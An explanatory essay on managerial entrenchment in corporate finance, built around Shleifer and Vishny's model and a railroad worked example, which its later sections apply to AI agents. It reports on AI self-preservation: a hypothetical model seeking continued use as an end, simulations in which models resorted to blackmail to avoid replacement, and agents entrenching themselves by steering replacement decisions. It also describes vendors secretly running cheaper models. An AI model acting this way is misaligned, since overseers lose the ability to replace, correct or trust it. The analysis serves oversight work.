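# Managerial entrenchment and AI agents: which lessons from corporate finance carry over

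## What it means for a manager to be entrenched

A manager is entrenched when they are protected from replacement, even if a replacement would serve the company's owners better. The idea comes from corporate finance, the branch of economics that studies how companies raise money and who controls them. It applies mainly to large listed companies, where thousands of shareholders own the business and a few salaried executives, who hold few of the shares, run it. If an executive does the job badly, somebody has to notice, find a better candidate and make the change. Economists have studied why this often fails to happen for most of a century.

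### Owners who do not run the company

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that nobody should expect the directors of a joint-stock company, who look after other people's money, to show the "anxious vigilance" of partners looking after their own. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, examined who had the power to choose the board of directors in each of the 200 largest railroad, utility and industrial corporations in the United States at the end of 1929. Shareholders elect the board to appoint and oversee the executives, but Means concluded that the managers themselves had the power to choose it in 44 percent of the companies, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth. The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case. Its largest shareholder owned 0.34 percent of the stock, its twenty largest together owned 2.7 percent, and no director or officer held as much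 as a tenth of one percent.

Managers can control a company they do not own because of the way shareholders vote. A small shareholder can stay at home, travel to the annual meeting to cast a vote that changes nothing, or sign a proxy, a form that passes the vote to a committee. The existing managers appoint that committee, so they come close to choosing their own successors. Means's closest parallel was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope. Shareholders did sometimes remove managers, but with difficulty. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had 14.5 percent of the votes, still had to fight a costly public campaign to get rid of the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana. Shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain threw out its managers only after they had become very unpopular for allegedly trying to turn their customers into vegetarians.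 Means had reasonably reliable information on fewer than two-thirds of his companies and admitted to guessing at many of the rest, so the 44 percent is an estimate.

In 1932 Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle published the larger work that grew out of this research, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which is the starting point for the study of corporate governance. They most feared self-dealing, in which managers divert the company's money into their own pockets. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) lists this as one of four concerns about managers, along with laziness, perquisites (comforts and prestige at the company's expense), and growth for the sake of running something bigger. The remedy depends on the kind of misconduct. A modest shareholding is enough to deter a manager from wasting a dollar of the company's money on a needless project, because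 he may get only a few cents' worth of prestige from it. It would not deter a manager who can pocket the whole dollar, so Berle and Means looked to the law.

### The conflict of interest

The modern account of the conflict comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). It starts from an agency relationship, in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on its behalf and make some of its decisions. ("Agency" here means acting for someone else and has no connection with AI.) Shareholders are the principal and the manager is their agent. Because both sides look after their own interests, they will sometimes want different things.

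Their central example is a founder who owns all of a company. If he spends a dollar of its money on thicker carpets, he is a dollar poorer, so he buys them only if they are worth at least a dollar to him. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, the same carpets cost him 95 cents, so he will buy them even if they are worth only 95 cents to him. A manager who owns 1 percent will spend a dollar of the company's money on something worth only a cent to him. Outside investors can foresee this. Suppose the company would be worth *V\** with the founder as sole owner, but only *V′* once he keeps a fraction *α* of the shares and spends more freely. Investors will then pay (1 − *α*)*V′* for their part. The founder has that money plus shares worth *αV′*, a total of *V′*, so he bears the whole loss, *V\** − *V′*.

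The manager therefore has his own reason to accept auditors and other restraints. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the manager spends on binding himself to good behaviour, and the loss that remains. They thought the most important conflict was probably over effort rather than perks such as carpets, since a manager with a small stake has little reason to take the trouble to find profitable new ventures.

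How much a small stake matters is disputed. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive who owns 5 percent of a company worth $1 billion and is considering a $100 million project that will return nothing. His share of the loss would be $5 million, a tenth of his wealth if he holds it all in the company's stock. Few people would pay that for the pleasure of running a slightly larger firm. They also cite Swedish data in which the average chief executive held 45 percent of his wealth in the company he ran. Ownership percentages therefore probably understate how well managers' interests match owners' when it comes to outright waste. A stake is less of a deterrent when the manager gets something more valuable than prestige for the shareholders' money, such as job security.

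### What is supposed to keep managers in line

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) names four pressures on executives to act in the shareholders' interest: monitoring by the board, the labour market for managers, competition in the firm's product market, and the threat of a takeover.

The board is the most direct of these, since it can dismiss the chief executive, but it depends on him for much of its information. Competition works through customers, who leave a company when its costs rise or its products get worse. That can take a long time, and a company with a strong market position can survive a poor manager for years.

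The labour market disciplines a manager through his reputation. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, compares him to the coach of a team: a bad season may not cut his pay this year, but it lowers what the next employer will offer. Pressure also comes from below, because junior managers know that their own prospects depend on the firm's record and that they can gain by stepping over an incompetent superior. Fama thought these pressures mattered more than anything shareholders do, since a sensible investor spreads money over many companies to avoid depending on one, and so has little reason to oversee any of them closely. He even suggested that the board might work best with the top managers on it, competing for the highest position. Because they could collude at the shareholders' expense, he also wanted outside directors there as referees.

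In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires enough shares to control a company against its managers' wishes and then replaces them. Fama called this discipline of last resort because it is so expensive. In the 1980s buyers used it, along with friendlier acquisitions, on an unprecedented scale. According to Ma and Shleifer, 143 of the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies, lost their independence in that decade. By 1986 Jensen himself had lost faith in boards and incentive pay, which he thought served the incumbents they were meant to restrain. He hoped instead that managers would be disciplined by takeovers and by heavy corporate debt, which forces them to pay cash out to lenders before they can waste it.

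None of these four pressures works completely. Shleifer and Vishny point to managers who still enjoy lavish perks, diversify into businesses at great cost to shareholders, and oppose takeovers that would have made those shareholders richer. Managers also have good reason to weaken the pressures, and they can do so in two different ways.

### Blocking removal and becoming irreplaceable

One way managers entrench themselves is to obstruct their removal openly, using legal devices called takeover defences. A poison pill lets every shareholder except an outside bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes some threshold, often between 10 and 20 percent. This dilutes the bidder's stake and makes control far more expensive. With a staggered board, only some of the directors, usually a third, stand for election each year, so a challenger who wins every available seat must still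 wait for a second annual meeting to get a majority. A golden parachute is a contract that promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a change of control. It is a less clear example, because it makes removal more expensive but also gives executives less reason to fight it. The later discussion of takeovers covers how much these devices cost shareholders.

The other way for a manager to become entrenched is to become so valuable that nobody wants to remove him. Shleifer and Vishny's example is a railroad that earns more cash than it needs. Its chief executive can pay the surplus out as dividends or spend it on upgrading the line. If he is the best person available to run a railroad, Shleifer and Vishny expect him to upgrade the line even when dividends would be better for the shareholders. The shareholders can't recover most of the money spent on track and locomotives,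 and his advantage over any successor now applies to a bigger railroad. They would therefore lose more by replacing him than if he had paid the dividend, so he can ask for a higher salary, better perks and more freedom.

Employees far below the top of a company also entrench themselves. In Shleifer and Vishny's other example, a secretary has an incentive to keep records or computer files in a way that is very hard for anyone else to figure out. A plant manager can hide the details of his operation from headquarters, or arrange always to be in the middle of a project that only he can finish. These employees use the employer's resources to make themselves hard to replace. Shleifer and Vishny call such spending manager-specific investment, and the next section covers their formal model of it.

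A board that adopts a poison pill understands what it is doing, which is why Shleifer and Vishny class such devices as a form of pay. The railroad upgrade looks like ordinary business, and directors may lack the information to judge it or may simply agree with the strategy. Even years later, it can be very hard to say whether a particular investment was a mistake. A pill also protects a manager whom shareholders would be better off replacing today. The railroad chief needs no such protection, because by the time anyone thinks of replacing him, keeping him really is the better choice. Shareholders lost out earlier, when he committed their money, and they keep losing through the terms he can now demand. Asking only whether the incumbent is the best person for the job now will therefore miss this kind of entrenchment.

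A simpler explanation for the new track is that railroad executives like building railroads. Shleifer and Vishny accept that the chief executive may enjoy it, but they argue that he would lay the track anyway, because making himself valuable lets him do as he likes in other matters. The simpler explanation is, they concede, extremely difficult to reject with data, because one can always say that executives did something because they wanted to.

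### Board ownership and company value

*Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) is the best-known early attempt to find entrenchment in company accounts. For 371 of the Fortune 500 firms in 1980, it compared the fraction of shares that the board owned with Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm divided by what it would cost to replace its plant and inventories. A high Q means that investors value the company at more than its physical assets, perhaps because of patents, a good name or good managers. The average in the sample was 0.85. If ownership only aligned the board's interests with those of other shareholders, Q should have risen steadily with the board's stake.

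After controlling for industry, size, debt, advertising and research spending, Morck and colleagues found that Q rose by about 0.062 for each percentage point of the company the board owned, up to 5 percent. Q fell by 0.016 per point between 5 and 25 percent, then rose by only 0.008 per point above that. A company whose board held 5 percent therefore had a Q about 0.3 higher than one whose board held almost nothing, and that advantage had disappeared at 25 percent.

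They read the first rise as the effect of incentives and the fall as entrenchment. Votes alone could not explain the fall, since a stake of 5 or 10 percent will rarely win an election for directors. They suggested that larger stakes often come with other things that make a manager hard to remove, such as long tenure, a board full of insiders, or being the founder. Past 25 percent, the board can probably already turn away any challenger, so a larger stake adds no security and the incentive effect shows again. The results for founding families gave this reading some support. In companies incorporated before 1950, having a member of the founding family in one of the top two jobs was associated with a Q about 0.15 lower, while in younger companies it was associated with a Q almost 0.47 higher. A founder's talent may be very valuable in the early years, and his descendants may simply be hard to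 remove.

Morck and colleagues had little theory behind the turning points at 5 and 25 percent and kept them mainly because they fitted best. They also acknowledged that an increase of 0.3 in Q seemed too large for incentives alone to produce, and that the causation might run the other way, since successful companies give their executives more stock. When they used profits in place of Q, only the initial rise was statistically significant.

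Later work casts doubt on the curve. Using more than 50,000 annual observations of companies between 1988 and 2015, Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues (2021) found in *Why are firms with more managerial ownership worth less?* that Q and managers' ownership are negatively related throughout, and that the older pattern of a rise that levels off appears only among larger firms. They attribute the contradiction to past performance and to how easily a company's shares trade, which leaves much less for entrenchment to explain. *Insider ownership and firm value* repeats the 1988 study and three other influential ones, and shows that the estimated relationship can slope up, slope down, lie flat or bend in either direction depending on which companies are in the sample. The fall between 5 and 25 percent is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment. Shleifer and Vishny's argument about the railroad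 does not depend on it, because a shareholding is only a rough measure of how hard a manager is to replace, and none of these studies documents a manager making himself harder to replace.

### Why AI agents invite the comparison

A company that deploys an AI agent in late 2026 gives an AI model tools, a memory and the authority to carry out tasks. The agent may write and repair software, answer customers, match invoices to orders, or prepare the figures a human manager uses to make decisions. As the agent works, the firm accumulates notes, scripts, instructions tuned to that one model, and connections to the company's other systems. These can resemble the secretary's files. If neither a different model nor an employee can follow them, the company is in the position of the railroad's shareholders, and may sensibly keep an agent that it would not choose if it were starting afresh. The comparison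 is weaker on motive, because the secretary wants to keep the job, whereas an AI agent draws no salary and owns no shares, though its vendor earns money for as long as the firm stays. But files that only one worker can use harm the employer equally whether or not the worker intended that.

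## How manager-specific investments work, with a worked example

The secretary's private filing system and the railroad's new track are both assets that the employer paid for and that are worth less under anyone but the incumbent, the person who holds the job now. How much this costs the employer depends on how badly the next person would do with the asset, whether the employer can get its money back, and what the incumbent can demand for staying. Shleifer and Vishny use these quantities in a small model, which needs only a little calculus, to explain why a self-interested manager will overspend even if he takes no pleasure in the spending.

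### The parts of the model

The incumbent decides how much of the company's money to put into a line of business he is good at. Call the amount *I*, and let each unit cost *p*. Before anyone pays him, the company is worth

V_inc = a_inc·B(I) − p·I

Here a_inc measures his ability, and B(I) is what the investment earns over the years for each unit of ability, after running costs and in today's money. B rises with *I*, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The alternative, the best person the company could hire in his place, is less able at this business, so her ability a_alt is lower than his. If she took over with the investment already made, the company would be worth

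V_alt = a_alt·B(I) − p·I

A successor could invest more, but she won't want to, because the incumbent has already invested more than she would have chosen. She would rather undo some of that investment, but Shleifer and Vishny assume that it is irreversible. For simplicity, they suppose that the assets have no resale value, though any resale price below the original cost would produce a weaker version of the same effect. Hiring many people is therefore a poor way for a manager to entrench himself, since his successor can dismiss them. A specialised plant that would sell only at a heavy loss works much better.

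The replacement gap is the value the company would lose by switching to the alternative now that the investment is in place. It equals the difference between the two values, which is (a_inc − a_alt)·B(I) because the cost *p·I* appears in both lines and cancels. The gap widens as the company invests more in the incumbent's speciality.

He negotiates his pay with the board after the company has spent the money, and his pay is a function *f* of the gap. It rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of the gap. Pay here means everything he gets the board to grant him, including company aircraft, donations to his favourite charities, and pet projects that the directors approve knowing they are wasteful. The directors can bargain this way without a particular successor in mind, as long as they have an idea of what similar companies earn.

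The incumbent's pay falls to zero when the company would do better under the alternative manager by some amount *C*, and the board dismisses him if the gap is any larger. *C* measures the board's leniency. If it is close to zero, the board replaces the incumbent as soon as somebody better is available. Shleifer and Vishny thought *C* was very high on many boards and probably rose with the size of the company. They also pointed out that managers can raise *C* directly, for instance by influencing the choice of outside directors, but they left that out of the model.

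The last quantity is *s*, the fraction of the company's shares that the manager owns (Shleifer and Vishny write it as θ).

### Why he invests too much

The manager receives his pay *w*, plus his share of what remains of the company's value once it has paid him. That comes to w + s(V_inc − w), or s·V_inc + (1 − s)·w. Substituting the pay function gives

s·[a_inc·B(I) − p·I] + (1 − s)·f((a_inc − a_alt)·B(I))

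He picks the *I* that makes this as large as possible. Differentiating with respect to *I* and setting the result to zero gives the condition for his best choice:

s·[a_inc·B′(I) − p] + (1 − s)·f′·B′(I)·(a_inc − a_alt) = 0

B′(I) is what one more unit of investment adds to B, and f′ is the manager's cut of each extra dollar of the replacement gap. The part multiplied by *s* is the change in the value of his shares. The part multiplied by (1 − s) is the change in his pay, less the portion he funds himself as a shareholder.

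At the level of investment that is best for the company, a_inc·B′(I) equals *p*, so one more unit earns exactly what it costs and does not change the value of the manager's shares. It still raises his pay, because the same unit would earn less under the alternative manager and so widens the gap between them. He therefore keeps investing. Each unit past this point loses more money than the last, and he stops when the loss on his shares from one more unit equals the gain in his pay.

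Economists had already studied assets that are useful only within one relationship, and they usually expected too little investment in them. A supplier who builds a factory to serve a single customer has to worry that the customer will later force down the price. Shleifer and Vishny instead predict too much investment, because their manager spends shareholders' money to make himself harder to replace.

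### The railroad in numbers

Suppose the railroad's chief executive has an ability of 10 and the alternative has an ability of 8. Let B(I) = 2√I and *p* = 1, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The board has no leniency, so *C* = 0, and the manager captures a tenth of the gap, so f′ = 0.1. He owns 5 percent of the shares. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

An extra $1 million spent on track earns $10/√*I* million, which equals its cost when *I* is 100, so the best investment is $100 million. It earns $200 million and leaves the company worth $100 million before pay. Under the alternative, the same track would earn $160 million and leave the company worth $60 million. The difference is $40 million, and his pay is $4 million in total for his remaining years in the job.

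The manager's condition is 0.05·(10/√I − 1) + 0.95 × 0.1 × 2/√I = 0, which simplifies to 0.69/√I = 0.05. So √I is 13.8, and he invests about $190 million. The table compares this with the best investment and with the amount he would invest if he owned only 2 percent.

| $ millions | Best investment | Manager owns 5% | Manager owns 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 | 190 | 392 |
| Value before pay | 100 | 86 | 4 |
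| Value before pay under the alternative | 60 | 30 | −75 |
| Replacement gap | 40 | 55 | 79 |
| Incumbent's pay | 4 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Value after pay | 96 | 80 | −4 |

The manager who owns 5 percent stops investing when the last million dollars returns only about $725,000, a loss of about $275,000. He bears about $14,000 of that loss through his shares, and his pay rises by about the same amount.

Shareholders lose in two ways. The extra track wastes $14.4 million, and the wider gap moves another $1.5 million from shareholders to the manager as higher pay, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. The manager gains only about $0.7 million, because the fall in the value of his shares offsets half of his raise. The other shareholders lose $15.2 million, or roughly $21 for every dollar he gains. Shleifer and Vishny likewise argue that executive pay may be small compared with the value of a company,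 but the spending an executive undertakes to increase it can be enormously wasteful.

Everybody would gain if the shareholders paid him an extra million to stop at 100. But he cannot commit in advance not to exploit his position once the track is laid, and the board may not know enough about railroads to recognise that 100 is the right number.

The transfer can matter even when there is no waste. At the best investment, the railroad is worth $100 million before pay and $96 million after it. Suppose the company could instead invest in something worth $98 million that any competent manager could run equally well. With no gap to bargain over, shareholders would keep the whole $98 million. Shleifer and Vishny accept that, for this reason, a board may sometimes turn down the investment that creates more value.

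### Why the board keeps him

By the time the directors review the chief executive, the $190 million has been spent and their decision can't recover it. If they keep him, the track will earn $276 million, less his pay of $5.5 million. If they replace him, it will earn about $221 million. Dismissing him to punish his overspending would therefore cost the shareholders nearly $50 million more. A sensible board ignores the sunk cost and keeps him, and he can count on this when he decides how much to spend.

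The result is more extreme for the manager who owns 2 percent. Once he has spent $392 million, the track will earn $396 million under him and $317 million under the alternative manager, so the board should still keep him. But if the company had hired the less able manager at the start and she had invested the $64 million that was best for her, it would have been worth $64 million after the investment and before pay. Under the better manager, after his pay, the shareholders end up $4 million worse off than if the company had built nothing.

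A 2 percent stake is realistic. According to Ma and Shleifer, people who run major companies often own at most a percent or two unless they are founders or heirs. A $392 million investment that is worth almost nothing is less realistic, because the model leaves out other limits on the manager. Shleifer and Vishny mention that the board could cap the investment directly. The board could also dismiss him if the company's market value fell far enough, even though he was the best person to run what he had built, and a hostile bidder might do the same. The figure is best taken as a measure of how strong the manager's incentive to invest is once his own shares no longer restrain him.

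The manager's incentive to overinvest depends heavily on f′. In this example the waste equals [f′ × (a_inc − a_alt) × (1 − s)/s]², so halving the manager's cut of the gap reduces the waste to a quarter. If he captured 2 cents of each dollar instead of 10, the waste would fall from $14.4 million to about $0.6 million. Shleifer and Vishny require only that f′ be less than one and do not estimate it. Ma and Shleifer's argument that a chief executive with 5 percent of the shares would hardly give up a fortune for prestige therefore partly applies here too. The manager in the example lets his shares fall by $0.8 million only because his pay rises by $1.5 million, and with less bargaining power he would waste much less.

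Halving the ability difference has the same effect as halving f′. If the alternative manager had an ability of 9, the waste would be about $3.6 million, and if she were as good as the incumbent, there would be none. The model is mainly about capable managers, because the incumbent gains more from tying the company to what he does well when he is much better than his potential successors.

Irreversibility matters just as much. Suppose the alternative manager could sell surplus track for what it cost. She would cut the railroad back to the $64 million that suits her, and the company would be worth $64 million under her however much the incumbent had spent. Overspending would lower the company's value under him but not under her, so the gap would shrink, and he would stop at $100 million.

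The example also shows that a large replacement gap is not in itself a sign of overspending. A chief executive on a fixed salary would gain nothing from widening the gap and would invest exactly $100 million, but replacing him would still cost the shareholders $40 million. Shleifer and Vishny think most investments that build on a management's strengths are probably good for shareholders, even though they also entrench the manager. An AI agent with no pay to negotiate may be in the same position as the executive on a fixed salary, unless somebody who gains from the gap, such as its vendor, also influences what the firm spends.

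### Promises that only one manager can keep

A manager can also entrench himself without building anything, through the company's dealings with employees, suppliers and customers. Some of these arrangements are explicit contracts. A loan agreement may make the debt fall due if the management changes, and Shleifer and Vishny note that several companies had recently issued bonds that had to be repaid in full if the company was acquired. The board sees and approves such terms, which limits how much a manager can use them to entrench himself.

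Implicit contracts, which rest on someone's reputation and which no court would enforce, are harder to police. Suppose a company pays an employee less than she is worth to it. The chief executive keeps her by promising promotion and higher wages later. She believes him because he has kept such promises before, because he favours her, or because she thinks he would keep his word even when doing so made little business sense. She has no reason to expect the same from a stranger. If he leaves, the company loses part of the value of his promise, and she may leave too.

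This gives the manager a reason to avoid written contracts even when they would cost nothing to draw up, since the company would keep their benefits after he left. Just as he might lay too much track, he might concede too much to win someone's loyalty, for example by granting a supplier an exclusive deal on generous terms. Shleifer and Vishny give a Hollywood example of loyalty that pays the manager. Steven Spielberg, whose films earned Warner a great deal of money, threatened to stop making them there if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left the company. Ross was one of the highest-paid chief executives in the United States.

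They use the same idea to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly. This is odd because one would expect the board to have already dismissed an executive whom investors are glad to lose. Suppose the customers who are loyal to him bring in $20 million, of which he takes $12 million in pay, leaving shareholders $8 million. If the board fires him, he takes those customers elsewhere and shareholders lose the $8 million. If he dies, most of the customers have no one to follow. The company might keep $15 million of the business and no longer has to pay him, so shareholders are $7 million better off. The board was therefore right not to dismiss him, even though the share price rises when he dies. However, the price would also jump if a lenient board had kept a bad manager it should have replaced, so the rise alone cannot show that implicit contracts were responsible.

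### Buying, selling and breaking up companies

A manager can change what he is compared against by changing which businesses the company owns. Shleifer and Vishny assume that directors will rarely force him to sell a division, so only a hostile takeover can break up the company against his wishes. He can then assemble a collection of businesses that suits him.

A manager's choice of investment depends on how secure he is. A star performer will expand the business he is known for, even when further investment in it loses money. A manager who is falling behind will look for a different business to run. Shleifer and Vishny imagine a chief executive with a background in marketing whose company has lost its technological lead. The company now has to sell an ordinary product on price, which a cost-cutter would do better. The chief executive can make his marketing skills useful again by buying a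 company with established brands.

An acquisition can save a manager's job even if he performs below par in the new business too. Suppose comparable companies earn 12 percent in his old industry and he earns 6, and the board will dismiss anyone who falls more than 5 points short. He buys an equally large business in an industry where others earn 10 percent, and he earns 8. The benchmark for the combined company is 11 percent and his result is 7, so he is only 4 points short and keeps his job. A manager in this position is willing to overpay. The model therefore implies that the worst acquisitions should come from companies that trail their competitors or have run out of opportunities in a declining industry.

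Selling a division affects shareholders differently. Suppose a division would be worth $40 million under the best manager in the industry, $38 million under the next best, and $30 million under its present one. If the two specialists bid against each other, the price will reach at least $38 million, and the seller's shareholders will gain $8 million or more. The present manager may be selling only because the division makes him look bad, but he doesn't need to sell it cheaply. Suppose instead that the same business is for sale and a threatened manager wants to buy it, though it would be worth only $30 million under him. To outbid the specialists he must pay at least $40 million, so his own shareholders lose $10 million or more. On this reasoning, divestitures should almost always raise the seller's share price, and acquisitions should often lower the buyer's, especially when the buyer competes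 against bidders with more experience in the target's industry.

This also accounts for the bust-up takeovers of the 1980s, in which a buyer acquired a diversified company and sold it off in pieces. The parts can be worth more than the whole because other people could run many of them better than the incumbents, and because entrenching managers elsewhere will overpay for some of them. A takeover specialist can therefore profit without changing the operations. Shleifer and Vishny did not regard every such profit as a gain in efficiency. A break-up helps when divisions go to people who can run them better, but does harm when they go to weak managers who spend shareholders' money to keep their own jobs. The later discussion of how to tell an entrenching investment from a useful one covers how well these predictions fit the evidence.

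### Simplifications and rival explanations

Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that they ignore how manager-specific investments affect what other employers would offer the manager. If these investments reduced his outside offers enough, he would not make them, which is the discipline Fama relied on. They also assume that a dollar of pay costs the shareholders a dollar and is worth a dollar to the manager, which they admit may be far from true. A company may be unable to raise an executive's salary openly because other employees would think it unfair or shareholders might sue. He would then take his reward in perks worth less to him than they cost, so part of the transfer would be wasted.

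Shleifer and Vishny (1989) take the manager's shareholding as given. A manager who owns a large enough stake might do best not to invest in making himself indispensable, and to sell the company to somebody who can run it better. They suggest this describes some founders close to retirement.

Economists disagree about whether entrenchment is needed to explain any of this behaviour. Some hold that managers do what is best for the company's market value. Shleifer and Vishny dispute this, citing evidence that some managers with small stakes resisted takeovers and made acquisitions that cost their shareholders money, and that some companies kept exploring for oil at a loss.

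The view that managers enjoy their projects is much harder to rule out. Shleifer and Vishny's main reply is that a chief executive's position does not by itself let him do as he pleases, so he has to work to acquire power. The two accounts also predict different patterns of growth. A manager who likes size for its own sake should welcome growth of any kind, whereas an entrenching manager should expand where he is strong and may keep the company too small where he is weak. But this test can't distinguish the two motives in a railroad manager who loves railroads, since he would lay the same track for either reason.

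Later theorists have disagreed about which investments entrench a manager. In the 1989 model, entrenchment depends on whether an investment suits the incumbent and cannot be reversed, not on how soon it pays off. Sridharan (1995), in *Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects*, assumes that managers know more than owners and also care about their standing in the labour market. In that model, managers choose long-term projects to build a reputation and short-term projects to entrench themselves. An owner can still benefit from letting the manager choose, even if that means accepting some short-term projects.

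Noe and Rebello (1997), in *Renegotiation, Investment Horizons, and Managerial Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In their model, managers who control investment policy lean towards projects that take too long to pay off, while shareholders who make the decisions themselves are too short-sighted. Paying managers early in their tenure and tying their pensions to short-run results reduce the managers' bias. Because the two models give opposite results, a project's length is a poor guide to whether a manager is using it to entrench himself.

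Stiglitz and Edlin argue in *Discouraging Rivals* that managers who seek rents (gains beyond what it took to hire them) distort the form of investment as well as its amount. A company could therefore invest the right amount in the wrong things. Baldenius and Meng (2010) add in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* that chief executives may entrench themselves by choosing complex projects, which increase their information advantage. That complexity also makes it harder for a board to estimate the replacement gap.

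## Who counts as the incumbent when the worker is an AI agent

A board that wants to estimate a replacement gap must first know whom it might replace. In the railroad example, that is the one man who chooses the investment, runs the track it pays for and negotiates his own pay. When the worker is an AI agent, these roles usually fall to different parties. A model does the work, a vendor collects the fees, and often one employee decides how the agent fits into the rest of the firm. Any of them could be the one that is hard to replace.

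### Translating the terms

Most of the quantities in Shleifer and Vishny's model have a counterpart when the worker is an AI agent.

| Term | The railroad's chief executive | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| a_inc | How well he runs this railroad | How well the current model does the work with the firm's existing scripts, records and connections |
| a_alt | How well the best available successor would run it | How well another model, or an employee, would do the work with the same files |
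| I | Track and locomotives | Instructions tuned to the model, scripts, stored notes, links to other systems, and the staff time behind them |
| Irreversibility | Track has little resale value | Nobody buys another firm's scripts |
| f | Pay, perks and freedom of action | Fees, job security or continued use, depending on who the incumbent is |
| C | The shortfall the board tolerates | The shortfall the responsible manager tolerates before switching |
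| s | His fraction of the shares | No shares; the nearest thing is the weight that training gives to the firm's interests |

A firm's investment in an AI agent's work can be hard to reverse, like investment in a railroad, even though files are easy to delete. The firm can't recover the months its staff spent writing, testing and correcting that work. Shleifer and Vishny's point about hiring applies to copies of an agent. Starting a hundred copies of itself doesn't entrench an agent, because a successor can shut them all down. A hundred scripts that the payroll and the warehouse depend on are more like railroad track, because they are harder to abandon.

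The 1989 model does not include handover cost, the one-off time, money and errors a successor incurs in taking over. In its railroad example, the alternative manager is worse at the job for as long as she holds it. A new AI model may eventually perform as well as the old one, or better, but the firm still incurs the handover cost.

### The model as incumbent

Shleifer and Vishny leave the incumbent's ultimate aims open. A manager may want wealth, fame or perks, and being costly to remove helps him pursue any of them. By the same logic, an AI model that pursued almost any goal through its work would have a reason to stay in use, even though it draws no salary.

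Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a hypothetical model of this kind, a "deployment influence seeker", which pursues selection for use as an end in itself. Its rents would be continued use. The later discussion of who judges the incumbent considers whether real models behave like this. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations in which some models resorted to blackmail when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

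A firm can check how an AI agent behaves without knowing its goals. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) examines personal AI agents that recommend purchases, without assuming that they have intentions or even consistent goals. It treats an agent as something that takes in a context and a set of prices and produces a recommendation, and tests whether the recommended products cost more, on average, when the agent can infer that the user is rich. If they do, the user is worse served whatever the cause, particularly if the user asked the agent to ignore their wealth. A firm could look for entrenchment in the same way, by checking whether an agent tends to choose tools and formats that only it handles well.

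Officially, a manager at the firm decides whether to replace the model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager who asks the agent to draw up a shortlist of replacements, or to estimate how long a migration would take, keeps the formal authority but gives the agent much of the real authority.

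A model's place in the firm also depends partly on its vendor, which can alter the model or withdraw it. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, warns firms that depend on outside models about silent changes in behaviour, pricing and availability.

### The vendor as incumbent

The vendor fits the role of incumbent better than the agent does, because it clearly earns money by staying. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) proposes treating an AI agent as if it maximised the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and concedes that this partly conflates the agent with its vendor. The assumption needs no special justification when applied to the vendor.

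*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes one form a vendor's rents can take. Vendors commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text the model reads or writes. Under this pricing, a vendor earns more when its agent writes at length or reasons longer than a simple problem requires, and it saves money by running the task on a cheaper model without telling the customer. The customer sees the result but not the work behind it. Competition should limit these practices, since a customer who notices can leave, but a customer who would lose $55 million by leaving will tolerate much more of them.

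At renewal, the firm decides whether to keep the vendor, which is a separate decision from whether to keep the model. If the vendor's next model can read the same stored notes and use the same connections, switching to it may take little work, while switching to a competitor's model means rebuilding both. The firm could therefore change models every few months and remain just as dependent on the vendor. Its replacement gap is much larger for the vendor than for the model.

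Unlike the railroad's chief executive, a vendor influences its customer's spending only indirectly, through the design of its product and its agent's recommendations. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a possible remedy based on the legal duty of loyalty owed by people who act for others. An AI agent would have to tell the user about facts that might create a conflict of interest. For example, an agent that advised a firm to store its records in a service run by the agent's own vendor would have to mention the connection.

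### The employee who built the workflow

In *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier*, Lawrence (2026) recalls advising the strategy team of a famous Formula One brand about ten years ago, when the team had just missed a world championship and strategy had taken the blame. The entire race strategy ran in one Excel spreadsheet, which a single engineer had built and only he understood. He was extremely good at Excel and had put years of expertise into the file. Lawrence calls the spreadsheet "a claim on power" and expects employees to do the same with AI agents, faster and on a larger scale.

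An employee with an AI agent that only they can direct is in the same position as Shleifer and Vishny's secretary, so their model applies directly. The incumbent is the employee, whose rents are pay, job security and freedom from interference. The AI agent is part of *I*, the asset that loses value when the employee leaves. The employee's manager decides on replacement, but may not learn how much depends on the employee until they resign. Switching to a better AI model doesn't reduce this dependence, because the same employee would have to direct the new model.

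Lawrence does not suggest that the engineer set out to make himself irreplaceable. People build such things to make their own work easier, and firms reward them for it.

To identify the incumbent, a firm can ask who gains when the replacement gap widens and who can influence the spending that widens it. A chief executive does both, and a skilled employee often does too, on a smaller scale. With an AI agent, different parties may do each, because the model may write the scripts while the vendor collects the fees. But if the model's choices reflect the vendor's interests, the vendor in effect does both. *Teaming Up with AI* describes the model's choices as likely to reflect those interests, whether by design or because the model absorbs them in training.

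### An incumbent with no shares

Within the 1989 model, the incumbent's shareholding is what Shleifer and Vishny call "the only force limiting" his investment. An AI agent owns no shares, so *s* = 0, and what the incumbent maximises shrinks to

f((a_inc − a_alt)·B(I))

This rises with every extra dollar of investment. B′(I) shrinks as *I* grows but never reaches zero, so each extra dollar still widens the gap a little, and the formula does not subtract the cost of investing it. In the railroad example, the manager's choice is √I = 10 + 0.2(1 − s)/s. With 5 percent of the shares, he invests $190 million. With 1 percent, he invests $888 million in track that earns $596 million, and with half a percent, he invests $2.5 billion in track that earns about $1 billion. As *s* approaches zero, his investment grows without limit.

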